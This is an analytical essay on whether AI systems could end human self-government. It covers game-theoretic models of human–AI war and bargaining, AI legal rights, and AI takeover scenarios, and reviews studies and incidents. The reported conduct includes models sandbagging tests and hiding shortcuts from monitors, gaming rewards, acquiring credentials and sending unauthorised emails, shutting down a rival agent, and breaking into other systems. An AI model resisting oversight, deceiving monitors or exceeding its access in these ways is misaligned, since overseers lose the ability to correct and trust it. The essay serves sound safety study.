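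Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Multiple-choice test scores are a poor guide to how an AI system would do in a war, and people and AI systems have never fought a war that either side could learn from. Both sides would have reason to bluff. Some people may also assume that machines will always be docile, and so put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent and see nothing to negotiate.

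### Promises from a growing power

A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger, even if both sides agree about everything. Suppose people and an AI system have resources worth 1 to divide each year for ten years. If they fight, the winner takes everything for the remaining years. This year the system has an even chance of winning, and each side would lose 0.1 in each of those years because of the fight. From next year, the system's chance of winning will be 99 per cent and the yearly loss will be 0.01.

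If people fight now, they can expect 0.4 a year, or 4 over the ten years. Both sides would prefer an even split, which would give each of them 5. But next year the AI system could get 0.98 a year by fighting, so it would no longer settle for half. The most that people can count on from peace is everything this year and 0.02 in each of the other nine years, or 1.18 in all, so they do better to fight now. The AI system may be sincere when it promises to keep to an even split, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it has grown stronger.

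Goldstein gives Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of this kind of attack, meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. He expects AI systems to gain power because developers keep adding data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems help build better ones. Sudden gains worry him most, since Fearon later found that rational parties may be able to keep bargaining if power shifts smoothly.

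Suppose that, in the example, the system's chance of winning rises by only five percentage points a year and the cost of fighting stays at 0.1. Next year people could still get 0.35 a year by fighting, or 3.15 over nine years, so even the hardest possible bargain would have to leave them that much. If they also got everything this year, they would have 4.15, slightly more than the 4 they could expect from fighting now. The same reasoning applies each year, so peace can last. By the tenth year, though, the system has a 95 per cent chance of winning, and people can hope for a share of at most 15 per cent and are guaranteed nothing. Slow growth makes war less likely, but people may still lose their influence gradually through concessions that are each reasonable.

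Some concessions change the balance of power in later disputes. Goldstein notes that Israel and its neighbours could not easily split control of the Golan Heights, because whoever held the high ground would also have the advantage in the next dispute. He thinks an off switch is similar. An AI system that accepted one, or people who gave one up, would be weaker in every later negotiation. The human veto is therefore among the hardest things for the two sides to bargain over.

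### Force and trade in the middle range

Fearon's model covers the fear of losing a fight, but an AI system might also hold back because it needs people. Bales calls this middle range of capability the Goldilocks zone. Systems should pass through it if capabilities grow steadily, but they might not stay there long. Bales suggests that a system could disempower people while its capabilities were growing, then leave them alone once they were neither useful nor dangerous, particularly if its goals were narrow. People might then regain local self-government, but only on the system's terms.

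It is uncertain whether any system would fall in this range, but uneven capabilities would make it more likely. For example, a system that was excellent at breaking into computers but poor at repairing power lines could seize power and still depend on human electricians.

A system in the middle range could trade with people instead of using force. Countries buy each other's goods more often than they seize them, because war is expensive even for the winner. People would probably retaliate against an AI system that attacked them, using whatever other AI systems they controlled. Trade could also protect the system, since people who profited from trading with it would lose that income if they shut it down. Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but that trade with many partners can make it more likely, because each country then depends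 less on any one partner. Similarly, an AI system that could buy what it needed from other AI systems would have less to lose from conflict with people.

Peaceful trade can still give one side power over the other. Bales mentions critics who see the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, or China's Belt and Road programme of foreign investment, as ways to gain power over poorer countries. If an AI system owned most of a region's power stations and employed half its voters, the assembly might never pass the electricity cap.

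Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that conflict between unequal parties need not end in destruction, since states have clashing goals and the powerful ones have not wiped out the rest. Like Thorstad, he adds that instrumental convergence doesn't establish *how much* power an agent will seek. In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne largely accept the general point but say that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only between parties of comparable strength.

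That reply makes the example of states less reassuring. A very strong state's weak neighbours may survive because other strong states or its own citizens would object. They can also survive without having any influence over the stronger state. The Isle of Man, for example, has lived peacefully beside a far stronger power for centuries but has no say in that power's foreign policy.

### Legal rights for AI systems

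Whether people and AI systems can trade at all depends partly on the law. At present an AI system is its owner's property. It can't own anything or enforce a contract, and its owner may delete it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this arrangement pushes both sides towards a fight. They represent it with the following payoffs, where an attack is anything meant to stop the other side permanently from pursuing its goals:

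| | AI system attacks | AI system leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI system 0 |
| People leave it alone | People 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side doesn't attack, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it does. So both attack and get 1,000, although both could have had 3,000. Threatening to punish the AI system doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete or retrain it. The two sides also can't rely on a contract not to fight, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it.

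Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AI systems make many small contracts. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and sue if it didn't receive it. It would also need the right to own what it earned and to claim damages from anyone who harmed it. In their model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but exchanges can continue indefinitely, and after 1,667 of them each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by a surprise attack. They point to similar effects of trade among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

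They argue that a right not to be shut down would do much less on its own. It benefits AI systems only by taking something away from people, so the systems would expect people to withdraw it as soon as it became burdensome. People have a reason to keep honouring contracts, because they also benefit from them.

The weak point in this calculation is the fixed prize of 5,000, because an AI system that captured the world's computers would go on using them. If those computers would bring it 4 units in every period after a victory, and trade brings it 3, then trade never becomes the better choice, however long it continues. Peace also remains only one of two stable outcomes. Even with contracts, a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back, so peace still depends on each side trusting the other to prefer trade, though rights can make that trust reasonable.

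For an AI system to gain more from trading with people than from permanently taking their resources, people must contribute more than the system could produce with those resources. Salib and Goldstein think this is possible even if AI systems become better than people at everything. They describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays a slower accountant $300 to do it because that half-hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI system with the goal of finding prime numbers might hire people to maintain its machines and save its scarce computer chips for mathematics.

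The argument works for chips because people don't need them to live, but people do need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI system short of energy has a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The pi system is close to this case because it already competes with nearby towns for electricity.

The proposal would also weaken human self-government. The model counts deleting or retraining an AI system as an attack, so the peace it describes requires people to give up much of their veto over systems that keep the bargain. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) responds to the worry that rights would outlaw an off switch altogether. It argues that courts constantly balance one party's rights against another's, and that with fair procedures the law would allow people to switch off a dangerous system that had rights. That may settle the legal question,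 but people would still need the practical ability to carry out a court's order to switch the system off.

Salib and Goldstein limit their claims to systems of moderate power, which they think covers a very wide range. They would deny AI systems any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their workings private, because each could upset the balance their bargain depends on. They take no firm view on votes for AI systems, though Goldstein suggests in his paper on war that a place in democratic institutions might make AI systems less likely to fight. If every copy had a vote, a system could outvote humanity by copying itself. A fixed number of seats would avoid this. People would then share government with AI systems, which is less than self-government but much more than having no say.

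### Many AI systems

The comparison so far has been between humans and a single AI party. If there are many systems, people may be able to break up an alliance against them, as Hume said women did with the alliance of men. Bales points out that people could side with some systems against others, and that even allies weaker than the aggressor would reduce its advantage.

Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model in which people are better off with many superintelligences than with one. Suppose any superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of sharing human values (the figure is only for illustration). If there is just one, people have a 30 per cent chance of surviving. If there are thousands, about 30 per cent of them will be friendly. If the systems bargain instead of fighting, the friendly ones would get roughly 30 per cent of the resources, and most people would much prefer a certain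 30 per cent to a 30 per cent chance of everything. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that things would go so smoothly. They note that the systems might fight, that the hostile ones might find it easy to destroy people even with friendly ones present, or that making a system friendly might leave it weaker than its rivals.

The model also assumes that each system turns out well or badly independently of the others. Carlsmith warns that copies of one system are very likely to share faults, and that systems from different companies may share some too if the companies train them in similar ways. In the extreme case, thousands of systems are either all friendly or all hostile, which leaves people with a single 30 per cent chance.

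People would also have to rely on the friendly systems to keep the others in check. Carlsmith calls a situation a global vulnerability if humanity keeps its power only because AI systems choose not to take it or because active efforts to restrict them succeed. A world with many powerful systems could easily have this vulnerability. The systems might join forces against humans, as people do against one another in Hobbes's account. They might also each stop taking orders separately, without any plan, and people would still lose control.

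An AI system might also have trouble with other AI systems. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) borrows an economic model of a "jungle", in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible begins with no strength, but it can use resources to gain strength and then use that strength to take more resources. If each step brings in more resources than it uses, the system takes from each owner in turn, from the weakest to the strongest, until it has everything.

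Gans then assumes that an AI system can improve itself only by switching on other systems with more specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. The paperclip system now has the same problem that people had when they switched it on. The specialist has a different goal, would soon be stronger, and would take the paperclip system's resources along with everyone else's. Since this would mean no paperclips, the paperclip system never switches the specialist on. It can safely use a research specialist, which would have no means of taking anything.

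The system could try to avoid this problem by giving the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it gains. Gans replies that the specialist could never be sure it had gained enough and might keep gathering power just in case, much as Bostrom's system keeps recounting its million paperclips. He leaves open whether an AI system could grow more capable while keeping its own goals. If it could, it wouldn't need a separate specialist, and the danger would return.

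Even with separate specialists, the result depends on the paperclip system being nearly certain to lose control of them. Suppose it could make 1 unit of paperclips on its own, or switch on a specialist that would produce 1,000 units if it stayed loyal and leave nothing if it didn't. A system that valued every paperclip equally would take the gamble if the chance of loyalty were better than one in a thousand. A superintelligence that had made any progress on controlling other AI systems might well think its odds were better than that.

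Gans concludes that a system which held back could get resources only through voluntary trade, so it could not make people worse off. But trade can harm people who aren't part of it. The pi system bought its electricity, and the nearby towns still ran short. The model also doesn't cover power that people voluntarily give AI systems, for instance by putting them in charge of an army or a power grid.

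### Whoever directs the AI

Some people who write about superintelligence think that a large enough advantage would end democracy whatever the system's goals were. Suppose a company owns a perfectly obedient superintelligence, and the company's director refuses a court order to hand it over. The government sends the police and then the army, but the system defeats both, so elections continue only if the director allows them.

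Rulers have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom might refuse. Democracy depends heavily on that need, and a ruler whose soldiers and workers were all AI systems would not have it. Hobbes took this balance for granted, but it can disappear between one person and everyone else, as it can between an AI system and humanity.

A nuclear weapon can't collect taxes or guard a parliament building, and it takes many people to build and use one. So it is little reassurance about superintelligence that governments have had nuclear weapons for decades without the people in charge of them taking over. A government might seize the superintelligence before the director could misuse it, but the government's leaders would then have the advantage.

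Two possibilities are more hopeful. Capabilities might grow slowly enough and spread widely enough that nobody ever gains a lead that others cannot counter, although spreading powerful systems widely also means that more of them could go wrong. Or designers might build a system that refuses every order to override an election. That would protect elections from whoever directs the system, but people would still have what Sparrow calls a master.

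If the advantage is overwhelming, it hardly matters whether the AI's goals are open-ended. An obedient system may want nothing for itself, and any open-ended ambition may belong to whoever directs it. A system acting on its own goals would need only a slight preference for what it could gain, if it were sure to win and would lose nothing by trying.

Open-ended goals matter much more when the system might lose. The lighthouse system faces a 1 per cent risk of closure each year. Suppose a successful takeover would remove that risk for good, and a failed one would lead people to put the lamp out at once. If the system's goal covered only the next year, obeying the assembly would give it a 99 per cent chance of success, so it would rebel only if its chance of winning were higher than that. If the lamp had to last a century, obedience would succeed 37 per cent of the time, and the system would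 rebel if it had a better chance than that of winning. If the lamp had to last five centuries, a 1 per cent chance of winning would be enough. If the goal had no end date, the lamp would be certain to go out eventually under the assembly, so the system would rebel if it had any chance of winning.

The assembly could try to win the system's cooperation with a charter that permanently protected the lighthouse. But a later assembly could repeal the charter, so the system would have as little reason to trust that promise as people had to trust the AI system that was growing stronger.

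## Whether current AI systems have such goals

The pi calculator and the lighthouse keeper are hypothetical, so a writer can give them any goal. Developers have less control over the goals of real AI systems. They train a system on examples and rewards, then have to infer its goals, if it has any, from its behaviour. The most capable systems in 2026 are language models, which often work as agents that run programs, use websites and spend hours on one task.

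To test the goal premise, researchers can give an AI agent a limited target and see whether it stops there. To test the resource premise, they can see whether it gathers more money, access or computing power than its task requires, and whether it prefers a sure modest gain to a gamble on a large one. Some models have gone past their targets, broken rules and taken access that nobody gave them. But they were nearly always working on an assigned task, and there is little sign so far that models carry an open-ended goal from one task to the next.

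### Why a test may not reveal a lasting goal

Suppose a tester tells a model to make as much money as it can, and it starts renting servers and hiding its profits. The next day, the tester asks the same model for a limerick, and it writes one and stops. The open-ended goal came from the first instruction, and it could still be dangerous because a company might leave that instruction in place for years. But people could remove the goal by changing the instruction, if the model let them. A goal that came from training would be much harder to find and remove.

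Many experiments cover only goals that models are given in their instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured how well agents kept to such goals over exchanges of more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted so little that the test was too simple to measure its limits. This is some evidence that models can stick to a goal they are given, but the experiment did not test for goals they might have without instructions.

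A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a news article on Anthropic's 2026 risk report, describes the company's warning that its models may do this more often than researchers can detect. A model could then deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It might do so because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly or because it is trying to get itself deployed with less monitoring, and researchers could not tell which from the low score alone.

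In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the Google model's reasoning about whether to tamper with a compiler, the software that turns code into working programs. The model reasoned that it must not, because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". One line of reasoning is weak evidence about a model's motives, but a model that held back only for this reason might not hold back when it expected nobody to write about it.

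Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61 per cent less often, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone judging the model by its reasoning alone would have greatly overestimated its improvement.

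### Stopping at a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) is the most direct test of whether models respect a limit. It tested two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on simple games. In one game the model had to keep a quantity near a target, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. At each of 100 steps, the quantity moved a little at random and the model chose how much to add. The model earned a point for every unit it added, but whenever the quantity was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of distance from the target. Each model played ten times, and both largely succeeded.

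They did worse with two quantities, each with a target of 100. In one game, GPT-4o mini played sensibly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity until it was more than 200 units above its target. In another, it began increasing the amount it added by five units at almost every step. By the 99th step, it was adding 325 units to a quantity already more than 10,000 above its target, which earned it 325 points and lost it about 110,000.

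Another game had no upper limit but gave diminishing returns. At each step the model divided ten units between two goals, and it lost points if the totals became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first goal from the 11th step to the end. By the scoring formula, its last ten units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 on the other goal. By then the imbalance was also reducing its score by 460 points per step. A hint about balance in the instructions reduced but did not eliminate these failures.

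Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models were doing more than losing track, because their failures resembled those of a runaway optimiser. The resemblance is only partial, since an agent maximising its points would have stopped. The models also erred in opposite directions when they had to harvest a stock that grew back. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, while GPT-4o mini let the stock fill up and then took too little.

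One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider is that the models were copying their own recent moves. Additions that rise by five each time do look like a continued number series. Another is that training had taught the models to assume, when unsure, that more is better. The difference matters for the main argument because only the second explanation would give a model a reason to get rid of an assembly that interrupts it. The games can't distinguish between the two explanations, because nobody in them could interrupt the models.

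*BioBlue* also gives no overall failure rates, and the models it tested are far less capable than those of 2026. If a current model ran a power station in this way, it could do great damage, but it would be more like Carlsmith's faulty grid controller than the pi system, because it would not resist the engineers who came to fix it.

Other agents stop too soon. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents had a fixed time to make a server that runs a language model work as well as possible, a job with no natural end, but they often settled on an early solution. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had a working server after 28 minutes, took a first measurement and declared itself finished. An agent that cared only about the server's performance would have used the rest of its time. Claude may have stopped because it was satisfied, or because it had learned in training to report back as soon as something works.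 It may also have lacked the skill to do better, in which case a more skilled model might not stop.

### Taking more than the task needs

In February 2026 Anthropic reported behaviour closer to what the resource premise describes. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, staff using Claude Opus 4.6 internally saw it aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, which give access to accounts and systems. In rare cases it also sent emails without permission. Anthropic said the model was trying to complete its task by any means possible, and that better instructions could correct this.

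A later model, Claude Mythos 5, treated another agent as an obstacle and shut it down. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, this happened when Anthropic put several Claude agents in a shared workspace where they competed for resources and good ratings. In the same tests, Anthropic saw attempts to hide bad behaviour from the raters and to lower another agent's rating. Anthropic had built the test to bring out such behaviour, so it is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

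In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in the test environment had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic first told Congress in a letter that the mistake explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but it later retreated from the letter, according to a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed its security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task".

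If that diagnosis is right, the models were like the debt-collection system that would commit burglary to recover £50 by Friday. Their goals were limited, but they had too few constraints on how they pursued them. Such an agent might override an assembly that obstructed its current task, but it would have no reason to spend years making assemblies powerless. It would become much more like the pi system if somebody gave it an open-ended task, such as increasing a company's revenue indefinitely. The instruction would then supply the goal, and the model's weak scruples would do little to outweigh it.

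Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training language models on people's judgements, thinks training itself may give models a goal. In the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current methods produce models whose goal is a high score and which will cheat, lie and manipulate people to get it. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* supports part of this argument. Its experiments used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with rewards, in four games with hidden loopholes. In one game the model could tamper with its reward, and in another it could take advantage of judging its own work. Models often learned to use such loopholes without being told to.

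Getting a high score on the current test is a limited goal, because the test ends and usually has a top mark. A model whose goal was to get high scores on every future test would have a lasting interest in who sets and marks the tests. A model with either goal might cheat on a test, so cheating on one test doesn't show which goal it has.

Christiano's main example is an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. He thinks it followed almost the same course as an attempt to take over the world would. The main differences were that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The agents thus showed some of the ability that the argument's advantage premise requires, but neither the open-ended goal nor the conflict with human decision-making. Christiano takes little comfort in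 this, and warns that a swarm of AI agents might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

Some researchers at Anthropic doubt that advanced models will usually fail because they are pursuing a goal. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes their study, which gave models the same problems many times. As the problems became harder, the models' errors became less consistent from one attempt to the next. The researchers therefore expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

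Kinne objects that the method requires problems with known answers, so it can't assess the open-ended work in which failures of governance happen. Another difficulty is that scattered errors show that a model is unreliable at carrying out its plans, but are weaker evidence that the plans have no common aim. A weak chess player, for example, blunders unpredictably, and more often in hard positions, but is trying to win throughout.

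### Attitudes to risk

In the tests with imaginary gambles, leading models were only slightly risk-averse in resources, so a small guaranteed payment would probably not satisfy them. Models seemed more cautious in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), where they chose laboratory experiments one after another and tended to avoid options with uncertain results. Yet 92 per cent of their written reasoning mentioned exploring, and a stated intention to explore did not predict how much a model learned.

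This kind of caution would not make a system content with a wage. A person who always orders the same dish avoids uncertainty, but might still bet their house on a coin toss. The study is more useful as a warning about questionnaires, because a model's description of its own strategy may not accurately predict the strategy's results.

### Whether models can work out the argument

A system can act on a reason to weaken the human veto only if it can recognise that reason, or if training has given it the habit without the reasoning. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark tested whether current models can recognise it. Eight models from eight companies read a bare description of an agent with a settled goal. The agent had to keep running to achieve the goal, people could override it, and it saw no benefit in being corrected. Clark asked what followed, and looked for three points in the answers:

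- The possibility of being overridden lowers how much of its goal the agent can expect to achieve.
- This is true whatever the goal is.
- The agent has reason to make an override less likely or less damaging.

Clark fixed the scoring rules before querying any of the models. In a first trial, none of the eight passed, because the rules required an explicit remark that the content of the goal didn't matter and no model made one. All eight made the first point and five made the third. The other three reasonably left it out, since the description put the override outside the agent's control and an agent has no reason to try to change something it can't affect.

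For the second trial, Clark separated people's ability to override the agent, which the agent couldn't change, from their likelihood of doing so, which it might change. Clark also no longer required an explicit remark, and planned to ask each model ten times. Of the 79 answers received, 76 made the first point, 78 met the test for the second and 60 made the third. Six of the eight models made all three points in most of their answers. OpenAI's model often hedged the third point, writing only that the agent "may" have such a reason, and many of the answers from DeepSeek's model were cut off.

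Only 11 answers used any vocabulary from the research literature, and none named an author. That doesn't show that the models worked out the argument on their own, because their training data probably included versions of it and the reasoning of seven of the eight is hidden. The scoring also could have been more independent, because a single AI model made by Anthropic scored every answer and could see which model had written each one.

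The test shows that most of these models can follow the argument when given its premises. As Clark says, it establishes nothing about what any system in use wants. A model can explain why an agent would resist oversight without wanting to resist it. Researchers have seen some models resist shutdown or oversight in artificial settings, but others don't, and the differences seem to depend on training at least as much as on capability.

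### How far alignment training carries over

If training matters this much, companies may be able to give models scruples strong enough to outweigh an open-ended goal. Those scruples would have to hold in situations unlike any in training, since no company can train a model on a real chance to override a parliament.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves, a very different task from advising someone else. It also helped to train models on stories about AI systems that behave well, and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the models' test scores but not their results in separate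 audits.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that one kind of training carried over to new situations and another mostly taught the model to pass the test, and Lindsey complains that the narrow outcome is common. If a company trains a model to obey electricity caps in a thousand simulated towns and then finds that it obeys one in a new simulated town, the model may have learned to respect elected bodies or just to handle electricity caps in simulated towns. The audits in *Teaching Claude Why* matter because they can reveal the difference,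 at least for situations that an auditor can stage.

### What developers and reviewers conclude

Google's account of Gemini 4 Argon is fairly reassuring. Dragan and Popa report that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Thezvi notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and that it is unclear how much this affects the results. People can read Argon's reasoning by default. It can often evade monitors that read this reasoning if it has a motive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks, which gives some protection against hidden plans that are difficult to carry out.

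Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model in most situations is very unlikely. It supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, details of how the company trained its current models, and tests of those models. Anthropic judges that each argument alone supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" by combining them.

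Combining arguments in this way is reasonable if they would not all fail for the same reason. But if models had learned to recognise tests, the tests of current models would be misleading, and much of the experience with earlier models might be too. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its report, along with the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly as they grow.

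Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was probably low as of July 2026. But they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing.

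Jurkovic and colleagues based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability is a reason to reject the advantage premise, since a system that can't defeat people's efforts to stop it can't end their self-government by force. But it isn't evidence that the system's goals are modest, and it will be less reassuring as models become more capable.
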